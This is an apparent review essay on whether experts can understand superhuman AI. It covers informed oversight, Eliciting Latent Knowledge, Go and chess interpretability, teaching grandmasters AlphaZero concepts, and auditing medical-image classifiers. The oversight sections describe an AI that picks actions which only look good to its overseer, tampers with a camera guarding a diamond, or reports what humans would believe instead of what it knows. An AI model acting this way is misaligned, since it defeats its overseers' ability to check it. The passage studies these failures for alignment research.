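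A score of zero is also possible only if the program always plays the same move in the same position. If it picks at random between two equally good moves, even a person who knows this can score no better than 0.5. A fair test would compare the person's score with the best possible score for that program, on positions chosen by somebody else.

### The theory behind the lazy version

The lazy version raises the problem of ensuring that the question-answering system reports what the program knows. Christiano had worked on a general form of this problem, informed oversight, for some years. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a version in which an overseer, B, rewards another agent, A, for its actions. B gives an action $y$ the reward $B(y)$, but B cares about the action's true value, $U(y)$. If A cannot predict how $B(y)$ will differ from $U(y)$, it gets the most reward by trying to do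 what is best. If A knows something relevant that B does not, it may get more reward from an action that only looks good, even when B is the more intelligent of the two.

B could refuse to approve any action it doesn't understand. Christiano objected that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, so following this rule would mean losing much of what makes a capable system useful, including actions like AlphaGo's move 37.

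Christiano also said that an overseer needs to understand only the facts a system knows, not everything it does. His example was linear regression, the standard method of fitting a weighted sum to data. Running a regression is far easier than choosing the weights by hand, but he thought that it probably knows nothing its user does not. This partly answers the objection about 20,000 features, because someone who understands the features and has the same game records may be missing no facts about Go, even if they could never recite the weights.

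In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) Christiano tried to define what it would mean for a question-answering system A to be better informed than a computation C. A's beliefs are the answers it gives. C may not answer questions, so an observer has to ascribe beliefs to it in some reasonable way. For example, one could assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves that it believes a pawn is worth three tempi, or extra turns. Write $\mathbb{E}_A$ and $\mathbb{E}_C$ for the two sets of estimates and $\mathbb{E}$ for the expectations of a person judging them. A dominates C if

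$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}_A, \mathbb{E}_C)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}_A[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}_A, \mathbb{E}_C)\big]$$

for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitably simple fact $\Phi$ about the two sets of estimates. This means that a judge who hears what both of them think will still go with A.

Suppose that a professional gives White a 60% chance of winning a game and KataGo gives White 80%. A sensible judge who heard both figures would move most of the way to 80%. If the professional dominated KataGo, the judge would settle on 60%, because the professional would already have taken account of everything behind KataGo's figure. No professional alone therefore comes close to dominating KataGo. Christiano hoped that large teams of people, or AI systems debating each other in front of a human judge, could dominate any computation C while using only slightly more computing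 power than C. He called a system that can do this universal.

Whether A dominates C depends on who is judging, because a judge who knows something that A doesn't will not always defer to A. An examination that satisfies a program's builders may therefore not satisfy an outside professional. Christiano considered this a defect in his definition and hoped someone would find a better one.

He allowed that the argument for why a method works may be harder to find than the method itself, may be much longer, or may not exist. A universal system would then have to learn from the method's track record that its beliefs are reliable, and also work out what those beliefs are about. The objection that knowledge may be incompressible therefore still applies. The theory requires a report of what the program believes, which may be possible even when nobody can say why the beliefs are right.

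Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider how to train a system that gives such reports in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera could also produce a good video. To predict that video correctly, the network must in some sense represent the swap or the tampering. They therefore want to add a "reporter", a second output that uses the same internal activity to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

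People can train the reporter only on cases where they are confident of the answer, and two very different reporters would give the same answers in those cases. A "direct translator" puts what the network has computed into human terms, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. They disagree only when the person would be mistaken, and the trainers cannot supply correct answers for cases that fool them. If some of the training answers are wrong, training will even favour the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes.

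A question-answerer for KataGo could fail in the same way. After training on professionals' judgements of ordinary positions, it might give the answers a professional would give, and it would be least reliable about the moves that professionals do not understand. Search can partly remedy this, because a long enough search can often determine whether a group of stones will survive, even when professionals are unsure. But it cannot show whether the reason given for a move is the network's reason.

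Christiano and colleagues considered a series of improvements to the training and found a way each could fail. They were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so this does not mean that simple methods would fail on KataGo. In the abstract of a talk, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano says that a solution would still be valuable if it worked only in straightforward cases, where there is little doubt about what a model knows or how to describe it to a person.

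### Attempts since 2021

Nobody has announced meeting Filan's challenge, even at the silver-medal level. The strategies that beat KataGo in 2022 came from a program trained to play against it, not from anyone's understanding of its network, so Filan's first sign of success was missing too.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, tried to extract knowledge from KataGo in order to teach it to people. They looked only at the value network. They took positions from games that KataGo had played against itself, removed stones in every combination and recorded how the network's estimate of White's chances changed. For a set of stones $S$, the part of the estimate that depends on all of them being present together is

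$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

where $v(T)$ is the estimate, in log-odds, when only the stones in $T$ are left. With two stones, this is the value with both, minus the values with each one alone, plus the value with neither. If these are 1.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0, then $I = 0.6$, so the pair is worth 0.6 more than the two stones separately. They used a similar formula for effects that appear when any one of a set of stones is present.

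The number of combinations doubles with each stone, so Zhou and colleagues studied ten stones at a time, which gives 1,024 combinations, and treated the others as fixed background. Between 100 and 250 patterns were usually enough to reproduce the network's estimates closely. These patterns describe only ten stones in one position, and the researchers considered even that too many to teach, so they looked for smaller groups of stones that many patterns shared and asked professional players about them. Some results made sense to the professionals, such as the low value the network gave to a stone they also considered wasted. Others confused them. One group of four stones favoured White by 1.34, but replacing one with another stone made it favour Black by 1.71. This might be knowledge that professionals lack, or it might come from running the network on boards that, with stones missing, would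 never arise in a game.

This work did not cover KataGo's policy network or its search, so it left out most of the planning that had attracted Filan to Go. Researchers have made some progress in understanding planning in chess programs. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, and finds signs that its network looks ahead to future moves internally, before any search. The main technique was activation patching, which replaces part of the network's internal activity with activity from another position to see how the output changes. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends this research. But researchers are still far from knowing everything the network finds when it looks ahead, and Leela is much more complex than the small networks whose planning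 has been described in detail.

The best indication of how far researchers are from knowing everything a Go program knows comes from networks that do much simpler tasks. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. One family finds the position of the second-largest number in a list, which a programmer could do in a few lines of code. In January 2026, the largest network in the collection that the researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32 weights. They had put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights and failed, and KataGo's networks have tens of millions.

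These researchers also define full understanding in a measurable way. An explanation must allow someone to work out the network's accuracy from its structure, without testing it on examples. They count, in bits, the facts about the weights that they had to check for the explanation, and add a penalty for any accuracy it leaves unexplained. Understanding is full if the total is no larger than the amount of selection, also in bits, that training used to find the weights. For a network with ten weights that makes about one error in 13,000, they counted roughly 40 bits and judged that this plausibly met the standard. They relied largely on checking every case. The number of cases grows exponentially in deeper networks, so the same approach would produce an explanation far longer than the list of weights.

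The network with 432 weights also shows a problem with Filan's second sign of success. It finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy, using 16 internal units. The researchers worked out roughly what five of the units do, and used the idea to build a somewhat larger network by hand that is 99% accurate. But they could not match most of the trained network's units to those in their own, and they still could not derive the trained network's accuracy. Similarly, a handwritten Go program as strong as KataGo would not prove that its programmers understood KataGo, unless it also made KataGo's mistakes.

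## Testing understanding by teaching experts what the system knows

Some researchers aim to understand individual pieces of a program's knowledge, a more modest goal than understanding all of it. They count a piece as understood once experts can learn it and use it on new cases. This applies Michie's ultra-strong criterion to students who may already be among the best in the world.

The philosopher of science Henk de Regt proposes a similar criterion, that scientists find a theory intelligible when they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who understands that a gas consists of moving molecules can say straight away that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder. The physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues extended this idea to machines in *On scientific understanding with artificial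 intelligence* (2022). They hold that an AI system has scientific understanding if it can recognise such consequences, use them in a new context and pass its understanding on to a human expert. They propose a test in which the system teaches a student and a referee then questions both. The system passes if the referee cannot tell whose explanations are better.

Krenn and colleagues wanted their test to show whether the machine understands. It would also be a useful and demanding way to check whether people understand a machine such as a chess program, because students have to explain what they learned. Experiments so far have mainly measured whether experts choose the right answer more often after a lesson, which is an easier test.

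### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach four chess grandmasters ideas that AlphaZero uses but people do not. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), reports the same experiment.

They began by looking for concept vectors, which are directions in a network's internal activity that each stand for one idea the network uses. When AlphaZero examines a position, a late layer of its network produces 16,384 numbers. A concept vector gives each number a weight, and the weighted sum indicates how strongly the idea is present. This assumes that the network stores ideas in this simple form. The assumption has worked well in many networks, but the method will miss any idea that AlphaZero stores in another way.

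Researchers usually find a concept vector by collecting positions that people have labelled, such as positions with an exposed king. Schut and colleagues wanted ideas that nobody could label yet, so they took their examples from AlphaZero's search. In each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it had examined and rejected. If AlphaZero preferred a line because of some idea, that idea should be more strongly present along it. They therefore looked for the vector $v$ that solves

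$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z^{+}_{t} \ \ge\ v \cdot z^{-}_{t,j} \quad \text{for all } t \le T,\ j \le \tilde{T}$$

Here $z^{+}_{t}$ is the layer's activity $t$ moves into the preferred line, and $z^{-}_{t,j}$ is its activity at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off at move $j$. Each line is $T$ moves long, and a rejected line can branch off no later than move $\tilde{T}$. The term $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Keeping it small pushes most of them to zero, so the vector depends on only a few of the 16,384 numbers. The problem is convex, so standard software can find the best solution. When AlphaZero seems to prefer a line because it *avoids* something, the inequality is reversed.

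Suppose the layer had only three numbers, (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) on the preferred line and (0.3, 0.2, 0.6) on a rejected one. The vector (1, 0, 0) uses only the first number and meets the condition because 0.9 is greater than 0.3. As printed, the formula also allows a vector of zeros, so a working version has to require some minimum gap between the two lines.

This produces many vectors, a lot of which apply to only one position or represent something every chess player knows. Schut and colleagues removed most of them with two filters.

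The first filter was whether another network could learn the concept. They used each vector to find further positions in which the same inequalities held, which they called prototypes. Then they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than a fifth of these positions. They trained it on some of the prototypes by reducing

$$\sum_{x} \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(x),\ \pi_{\text{student}}(x)\big]$$

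where $\pi(x)$ is a network's list of move probabilities in position $x$ and KL measures how far apart two such lists are. They tested the student on the remaining prototypes and compared it with a student that had trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

The second filter was novelty. They ran the network on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and worked out the main directions in which its activity varied in each set. Let $u^h_i$ be the directions from human games and $u^a_i$ those from AlphaZero's. The novelty score of a concept is

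$$\min_{\beta} \Big\| v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u^{h}_i \Big\|^2 \;-\; \min_{\gamma} \Big\| v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u^{a}_i \Big\|^2$$

The first term is the part of $v$ left unexplained by the best reconstruction from $k$ human directions, and the second is the same for AlphaZero's directions. The researchers kept a concept only if the score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed another 27.1%.

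The score is a reasonable first check, but it compares games, not what people know. A grandmaster may know an idea but rarely get a chance to use it in human play. The grandmasters also found a quarter of AlphaZero's moves before any teaching, so they could already handle some of the positions.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik already knew AlphaZero well, as a co-author of *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, which had found many familiar human concepts in its network. Each player studied three or four of the new concepts, and they worked at home in three phases:

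1. They spent two hours on four puzzles for each concept, writing down their moves and their thoughts.
2. They spent one hour studying the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines.
3. They spent two hours on four new puzzles for each concept.

The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases. They never named or described a concept, or said which puzzles belonged together.

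In one puzzle, White has to develop a bishop. The grandmaster put it on e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, tempting Black to chase it with a pawn move to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn move weakens the shelter around Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better position, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn on h6. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

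All four players improved:

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

The journal version gives the fourth player's final score as 7 of 15, but the gain of six percentage points printed beside it fits 7 of 16.

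This evidence looks weaker when the answers are grouped by player or by concept. If all 104 answers were independent, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. But answers from the same player are not independent, since a player who has a good day or learns a general lesson does better on all of them. Counting each player once gives gains of 42, 25, 17 and 6 percentage points. The average is 22, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 46, so the data are consistent with anything from no effect to a very large one. Grouped by concept, scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur 11% of the time.

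Schut and colleagues report much stronger statistics, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept and a standard error of 0.12, which puts the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks like a mistake, because thirteen whole-number changes with this average, eight of them positive and two negative, have a standard error of at least 0.32 by the usual formula. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors. Schut and colleagues do describe the study as only a proof of concept and call for a larger one.

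A bigger weakness is the lack of a control group. The researchers had chosen positions in which the final AlphaZero disagreed with a weaker version of itself, so the obvious move was often wrong. After an hour with the solutions, a grandmaster might have learned only to distrust obvious moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they argue that top players already look for unusual ideas. Their experiment with networks did include a comparison, a student trained on random positions. They could have added one for the grandmasters just as easily. Different players studied different concepts, so each could have been given a few puzzles on a concept that only another player had studied.

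The first phase also measures a player's knowledge imperfectly. Players had two hours for 12 puzzles, an average of ten minutes each, so a grandmaster may have missed an idea for lack of time.

The way the researchers marked answers is also a problem. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move and the player's comments showed no faulty reasoning. But AlphaZero's move is not always the only good one, and they did not remove puzzles in which other moves were about as strong. In one drawn ending, AlphaZero forced the draw immediately. A grandmaster called this "definitely a wrong move" in practice, because other moves kept the draw and gave a human opponent chances to go wrong. The marking could also hide learning, since players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the third phase and then chose another.

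*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people need new words for machine concepts, which it describes as "alien, but learnable". "Learnable" is plausible, but the evidence for it is four players and a gain of 11 puzzles. On one concept, giving up material to gain space, a player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but not on a new puzzle afterwards.

### Teaching ophthalmologists to see sex differences in the retina

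The retinal classifier allows a cleaner test in one respect, because answers can be checked against the patient's record rather than the network's output. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used a network as a source of hypotheses about how men's and women's retinas differ, and checked each hypothesis on photographs the network had not been given.

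The researchers trained a standard image-recognition network on only 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes. They examined it with heat maps, which highlighted the optic disc and the blood vessels. They also altered photographs step by step to make the network more confident that the patient was male, or that the patient was female. The "male" versions acquired thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc. The researchers drew 14 hypotheses from these pictures, such as that men have more branches in their retinal vessels.

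They measured all 14 features in 100 new photographs, and nine differed significantly between men and women in the expected direction. They then measured those nine in another 400 photographs, with a correction for testing several hypotheses at once, and five held up. In men:

- the network of blood vessels is longer;
- it has more junctions;
- it has more branches;
- vessels cover more of the upper outer quarter of the retina;
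- the area around the optic disc is darker.

The second check was worth doing because, for example, the difference in the number of junctions shrank from 0.98 standard deviations in the first set to 0.30 in the second.

The researchers then tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Each person saw 100 pairs of photographs, one of a man and one of a woman, and had to pick the man. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the others 52.0%, neither significantly better than guessing. Everyone then trained for about 15 minutes, first watching a short presentation on the new features and then working through 50 practice pairs with the answers shown. On another 100 pairs without answers, the ophthalmologists reached 65.9% and the others 66.2%.

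This study provides much firmer evidence of learning than the chess study. It involved 57 people and thousands of answers, and the improvement was large compared with the differences between people. Medical experience made no difference, perhaps because no ophthalmologist practises this task. Delavari and colleagues compare the task to determining the sex of day-old chicks, which professionals take years to master. In an earlier experiment with chicks, beginners matched the professionals once somebody had pointed out the right feature.

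It is less certain that people improved because of the five features. All participants received both the presentation and the practice with answers, and practice alone might have taught them something. A rough calculation supports this suspicion. If a feature differs between men and women by $d$ standard deviations and follows a bell curve, an ideal observer who uses only that feature picks the right photograph with probability

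$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The strongest of the five features has $d = 0.30$, which gives 58%. If all five were independent, together they would amount to $d = 0.55$ and give 65%. But vessel length, junctions and branches are closely related, so the real figure is probably lower. People who averaged 66% had therefore probably picked up some other cue as well, unless the test photographs happened to show larger differences. A third group that practised with answers but saw no presentation would have settled the matter.

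### How much of the network's skill the lesson explained

The ophthalmologists' score can be compared directly with the network's area under the curve (AUC), the usual measure of such a network's skill. AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen man's photograph a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman's, which amounts to picking the man from a pair. The network's AUC was 65.8% on photographs from a public collection and 72.8% on photographs from a Vancouver hospital. The ophthalmologists scored 65.9%, about the same as the lower figure, and Delavari and colleagues suggest that people may have acquired all of the network's knowledge.

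Equal scores don't establish this, since two observers can each be right two-thirds of the time while relying on different features. The researchers could have checked whether the trained ophthalmologists and the network made mistakes on the same pairs. They verified that the five features differ between men and women, but the network may have relied on something else in the same parts of the picture. Networks trained on far more photographs are also much more accurate than this one. The network of Korot and colleagues has an AUC of 93%, and one that Poplin and colleagues trained on almost 1.8 million photographs reached 97%. The ophthalmologists scored 16 points above the 50% expected from guessing and the best network scored 47 points above it, so about two-thirds of that network's skill remains unexplained. This fraction is approximate because the photographs differed.

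Some of the missing knowledge may concern the fovea. Korot and colleagues' network lost much of its accuracy on eyes with disease there, but none of the five verified features involves that region. Delavari and colleagues note that earlier studies had also pointed to it, but that they themselves never tested most of it because their visualisations did not draw their attention to it. People can learn only the features that somebody notices in the pictures, so this method is likely to miss the subtlest features a network uses.

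### Professional Go players and AI

Professional Go players have been learning from superhuman programs since 2017, when strong ones became freely available. This is by far the largest case of experts learning from such systems, although it was not an experiment. *Computers and chess masters* describes research by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of professionals' moves was fairly stable until early 2017, rose by over half a percentage point within a year, and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved much more than older ones.

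The best evidence that the programs caused the general improvement comes from South Korea. Shin and colleagues found that players serving in the army, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. Military service may also have reduced their other training, but the comparison makes it hard to argue that players would have improved anyway.

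Some of what professionals learned is easy to identify. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, gives an example in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned entirely by playing itself, rediscovered the standard sequences that people play in the corners of the board. It then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professionals now study and use. Silver says professionals also study and use AlphaGo's move 37, a "shoulder hit" (a stone placed diagonally against an enemy stone) on the fifth line from the edge. Players had learned to use shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line.

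Players could have done much of this by copying. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves over 300 years of games increasingly matched the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, with a steep rise since 2017. It suggests that players copy the program's solutions and keep using them. Openings are the easiest part of the game to copy because the same positions recur and players can memorise the replies. However, *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* cites a finding by Shin and colleagues that professionals' openings between 2018 and 2021 showed a marked increase in innovation, along with better moves. Copying a small set of recommended sequences would not by itself explain more variety.

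The middle of the game is a better test because players soon reach positions they cannot have memorised. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how far different parts of the board depend on each other in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They used KataGo to estimate who would own each point at the end of the game, added random stones and recorded which groups and disputed areas changed together. They defined the "tension" of a position as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these connection strengths. If $n$ areas all affect each other with strength $w$, the tension is $(n-1)w$, so it rises with both the number and the strength of the connections.

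Tension in professional games rose after 2016 to a level close to that of strong programs. Better play alone doesn't explain this, because stronger human players have lower tension than weaker ones. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that professionals learned from AI to leave more of the board unsettled instead of simplifying it early. But the rise began around 2008, long before any program was superhuman, and the measure relies on KataGo's evaluations. Professionals still make more errors as fights accumulate in the middle of the game, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low. Professionals appear to have learned to enter positions like those the programs play, but not to handle them as well as the programs do.

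### Why better performance does not establish understanding

The Go players' improvement is also weak evidence that they understand the programs. Most of them learned from lists of recommended moves and estimated chances of winning, without any account of what the network computes. Five years of study by many of the world's best players did not lead them to the strategies that another program used to beat KataGo in 2022. Students naturally concentrate on what their teacher does well, so learning from a system is a poor way to find its faults.

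Scoring experts only against the system's own answers makes this worse. If AlphaZero had a mistaken preference and a grandmaster learned it, the grandmaster's score in the chess experiment would rise. The retinal study avoids this problem, since a wrong belief about men's retinas would lower the ophthalmologists' scores. In Go and chess, experts could check the positions with a different program or a much longer search, although strong programs may have the same blind spots.

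A second difficulty is that a student may do the right thing for a different reason. After seeing AlphaZero's bishop move, the grandmaster explained that the pawn on h6 made one of Black's plans less effective and gave White's own pawns something to attack. Schut and colleagues thought the queen sacrifice was the most interesting point. Both explanations are sensible, and either could help a player find similar moves. Neither comes from the concept vector, which is only a list of weights, and the researchers admit that it is unclear what this concept's puzzles have in common. They showed that strengthening a vector inside the network can make AlphaZero better at puzzles on the same theme, but they did this with concepts that people had already labelled. For the concepts they taught, the link between the vector and the players' improvement is unproven.

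Good results on the taught concepts are also weak evidence that experts could understand the rest of AlphaZero's knowledge, because the concepts were selected partly for being teachable. Fewer than 2% of the original concepts passed both filters, and the first filter kept those that a weaker network could learn quickly. Even with these concepts, the grandmasters still missed 28 of 52 puzzles after the lesson.

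Successful teaching shows that the system's skill includes patterns that experts can use, at least in part. It is better evidence of this than an expert's feeling of having understood. To get closer to de Regt's criterion, the experts would have to say what follows from the idea as well as find the next move. Nisan's test for explanations would also work on people. A grandmaster who understood the bishop move could predict which change to the position would make AlphaZero stop playing it. Schut and colleagues similarly suggest that players in future lessons could try their own moves and see how AlphaZero replies. Players could then find cases where their explanation predicts the wrong move.

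## Expert audits that look for features the system should not use

Supporters of expert audits think that experts can check a system without understanding most of how it works. The experts need to find out which features of the input its answers depend on, and then judge whether the system should use those features. For example, if a network classifies photographs of moles, a dermatologist would object if its answer depended on a ruler lying beside the mole, but not if it depended on the mole's colour. The dermatologist can judge this without being better than the network at the task or knowing how it combines its millions of weights.

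### Shortcuts in medical imaging

*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes several shortcuts that medical-image networks have used. One network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on the patient's hospital, which it inferred from the markers that show left and right. Systems for detecting a collapsed lung relied on chest drains, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. These systems could score well on test images and still miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has no drain yet. A skin-cancer system approved for sale in Europe responded to the purple ink that surgeons use to mark skin. Investigators discovered this by comparing its answers before and after applying the ink.

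Auditors had less to discover in older systems. ImageChecker, which US regulators approved in 1998 to help radiologists read mammograms, looked for two patterns its programmers had chosen: clusters of at least three bright spots, and lines radiating from a common point.

The usual check on a modern network is a heat map, but many teams have used heat maps carelessly. Some teams that built networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays published only one to three heat maps. DeGrave's investigation found that such networks relied on quirks of an image's source instead of signs of disease. Heat maps are also a poor tool for skin images, because they can't separate a mole's colour, texture and number of shades, which all occupy the same pixels.

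### How counterfactual images expose a feature

A counterfactual image is a copy of an image, edited just enough to change the classifier's output. If a network classifies a mole as malignant but classifies an otherwise identical image with a paler mole as benign, its output depends on how dark the mole is.

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) used such images to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless marks that resemble it. The final version of their paper, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

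They trained a separate picture-making network, or generator, for each classifier. It takes a photograph and a target score between 0 (benign) and 1 (malignant), and redraws the photograph so that the classifier gives it roughly that score. In simplified notation, training reduces

$$L = L_{\text{real}} + L_{\text{score}} + 3\,L_{\text{same}}$$

$L_{\text{real}}$ is small when another network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish the redrawn picture from a real photograph. $L_{\text{score}}$ is small when the classifier's score is close to the target. $L_{\text{same}}$ is small when using the generator to return the picture to its original score produces something close to the original photograph. The researchers chose the weight of 3 by eye, lowering it from 100, the value in the method they had adapted, until people could see what had changed.

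For each photograph, they asked for one version that scored 0.05 and another that scored 0.95. Auditors then compared the two versions with each other rather than with the original, so any blemish that redrawing always introduces would appear in both.

A generator can also mislead auditors by changing things that the classifier ignores. In the original method, the discriminator compared each redrawn picture only with real photographs that had received a similar score. If most melanomas in the collection had a hair across them, the generator would tend to draw hairs, even if the classifier ignored hair. DeGrave and colleagues changed the discriminator to compare redrawn pictures with all real photographs. To test the change, they trained a classifier on ordinary photographs, and trained the original and revised generators on photographs with a red dot added to every melanoma. The original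 generator altered the dot, which would have led an auditor to conclude wrongly that the classifier relied on it, while the revised generator left the dot unchanged.

### The dermatology audit

The five classifiers were two smartphone apps (Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection), an academic classifier called ModelDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier called DeepDerm, and a smaller version of the winner of a 2020 competition. Some other developers declined to share their models. The researchers used two sets of images: 20,260 dermoscopic images, taken through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin, and 889 ordinary clinical photographs. The audit had four steps:

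1. The researchers discarded a pair unless the classifier called one version benign and the other malignant.
2. Two dermatologists discarded pairs with visible drawing errors. To make the classifiers comparable, a photograph had to pass for all five. The audit used the 92 clinical photographs that passed and 100 dermoscopic images.
3. The dermatologists, working separately, looked at the remaining pairs in random order, without knowing which version the classifier called malignant. They chose the one that looked more like melanoma.
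4. They listed every difference they noticed and which version had more of it. They began in their own words. After 100 pairs each, the team grouped their descriptions into a standard list, to which they could still add.

Both dermatologists belonged to the research team, so it was important that they worked blind. The 192 images and five classifiers gave 960 pairs. Each dermatologist took about half an hour per set of twenty, or roughly 24 hours in total. Training each of the ten generators took between a week and a month on one graphics card.

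For every classifier and both kinds of image, the most common difference was a darker lesion, which the dermatologists noted in more than half of the pairs. Dermatologists also treat dark pigment as a warning sign. But the classifiers responded to the surrounding skin too:

| Feature | Version in which it was more prominent | Do dermatologists use it to detect melanoma? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Yes |
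| More colours in the lesion | Usually malignant | Yes |
| Irregular network of pigment | Malignant, for three classifiers on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Depended on the classifier | Not in established guidelines |
| Net-like texture of surrounding skin | Benign, for Scanoma and ModelDerm | No established use |
| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant in clinical ones | No established use |
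| Pinker surrounding skin | Depended on the classifier | No established use |
| Darker surrounding skin | Malignant in clinical photographs | No established use |

The dermatologists noted pinker skin in as many as 42% of the dermoscopic pairs for one classifier. The pink often covered the whole image evenly, which suggested a difference in lighting or in the camera's colour balance. To check this without the generator, the researchers shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and ran the classifiers again. Pinker images made DeepDerm's answers more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, as the pairs had suggested. The largest average change from any colour shift was a 0.17 drop in DeepDerm's score, which could easily change the answer in a borderline case. This test is the strongest evidence in the audit because it does not depend on the generator's images or the dermatologists'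 observations.

A similar check on darker skin raised the possibility that some classifiers treat dark skin itself as a sign of cancer, but it was inconclusive. Darker surroundings could come from a patient's skin tone, a shadow or a camera setting. When the researchers changed the brightness of the photographs directly, the results depended on which of three methods they used.

The researchers measured agreement about which version looked more like melanoma using Cohen's kappa,

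$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of pairs on which a dermatologist and the classifier agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, here one half. Agreement on 80% of pairs would give 0.6, and agreement on fewer than half would give a negative number. Dermatologists and classifiers generally agreed. Kappa was highest for Scanoma on both sets of images and negative for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which had played no part in its training. Scanoma was not the most accurate classifier, so agreement with experts about what looks malignant was a poor guide to accuracy. The two dermatologists usually agreed with each other about which features mattered and in which direction, but noted them at different rates, so the percentages are rough.

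These classifiers were not superhuman. All five did poorly on 282 photographs from Stanford clinics, the only images in the study known to be absent from every classifier's training data. Dermatologists could do the task themselves, had names such as "blue-white veil" for much of what they saw, and could consult research on which features indicate melanoma.

Even with these advantages, the experts could misjudge which features the system should use. Brown spots on the surrounding skin looked like a possible shortcut because no melanoma guideline mentions them. But the spots may indicate sun damage, and DeGrave cites a later study that found such damage more often around melanomas than around harmless moles. Removing the feature might therefore have removed a real clue.

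### Features that experts cannot name

Much of this procedure fails when a system detects something that experts do not. Ophthalmologists could still tell that two versions of a retinal image differ, but they might have no name for the difference and no textbook to consult on whether it is legitimate. Asking them which version looks more male would be useless, because they can only guess.

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues at Google studied eight classifiers for photographs of the retina, the front of the eye, and chest X-rays. Several did things clinicians are not trained to do, such as detecting low haemoglobin (a sign of anaemia) from a photograph of the eye.

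Their generator, StylEx, has thousands of internal controls, each of which tends to change one aspect of the picture. The researchers turned each control up and down, recorded how much the classifier's output changed, and kept the controls that changed it most consistently. Adjusting the controls one at a time separates features that DeGrave and colleagues' generators would change together. A panel of engineers, social scientists and a clinical specialist then discussed what each control changed and why that feature might help the classifier.

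As a check, the method recovered signs that doctors already know, such as the spokes that some cataracts form in the lens. It also exposed a shortcut in which thicker eyeliner raised the predicted chance of low haemoglobin, presumably because low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age. Anyone can recognise eyeliner, so this finding needed no expertise in reading haemoglobin from eyes.

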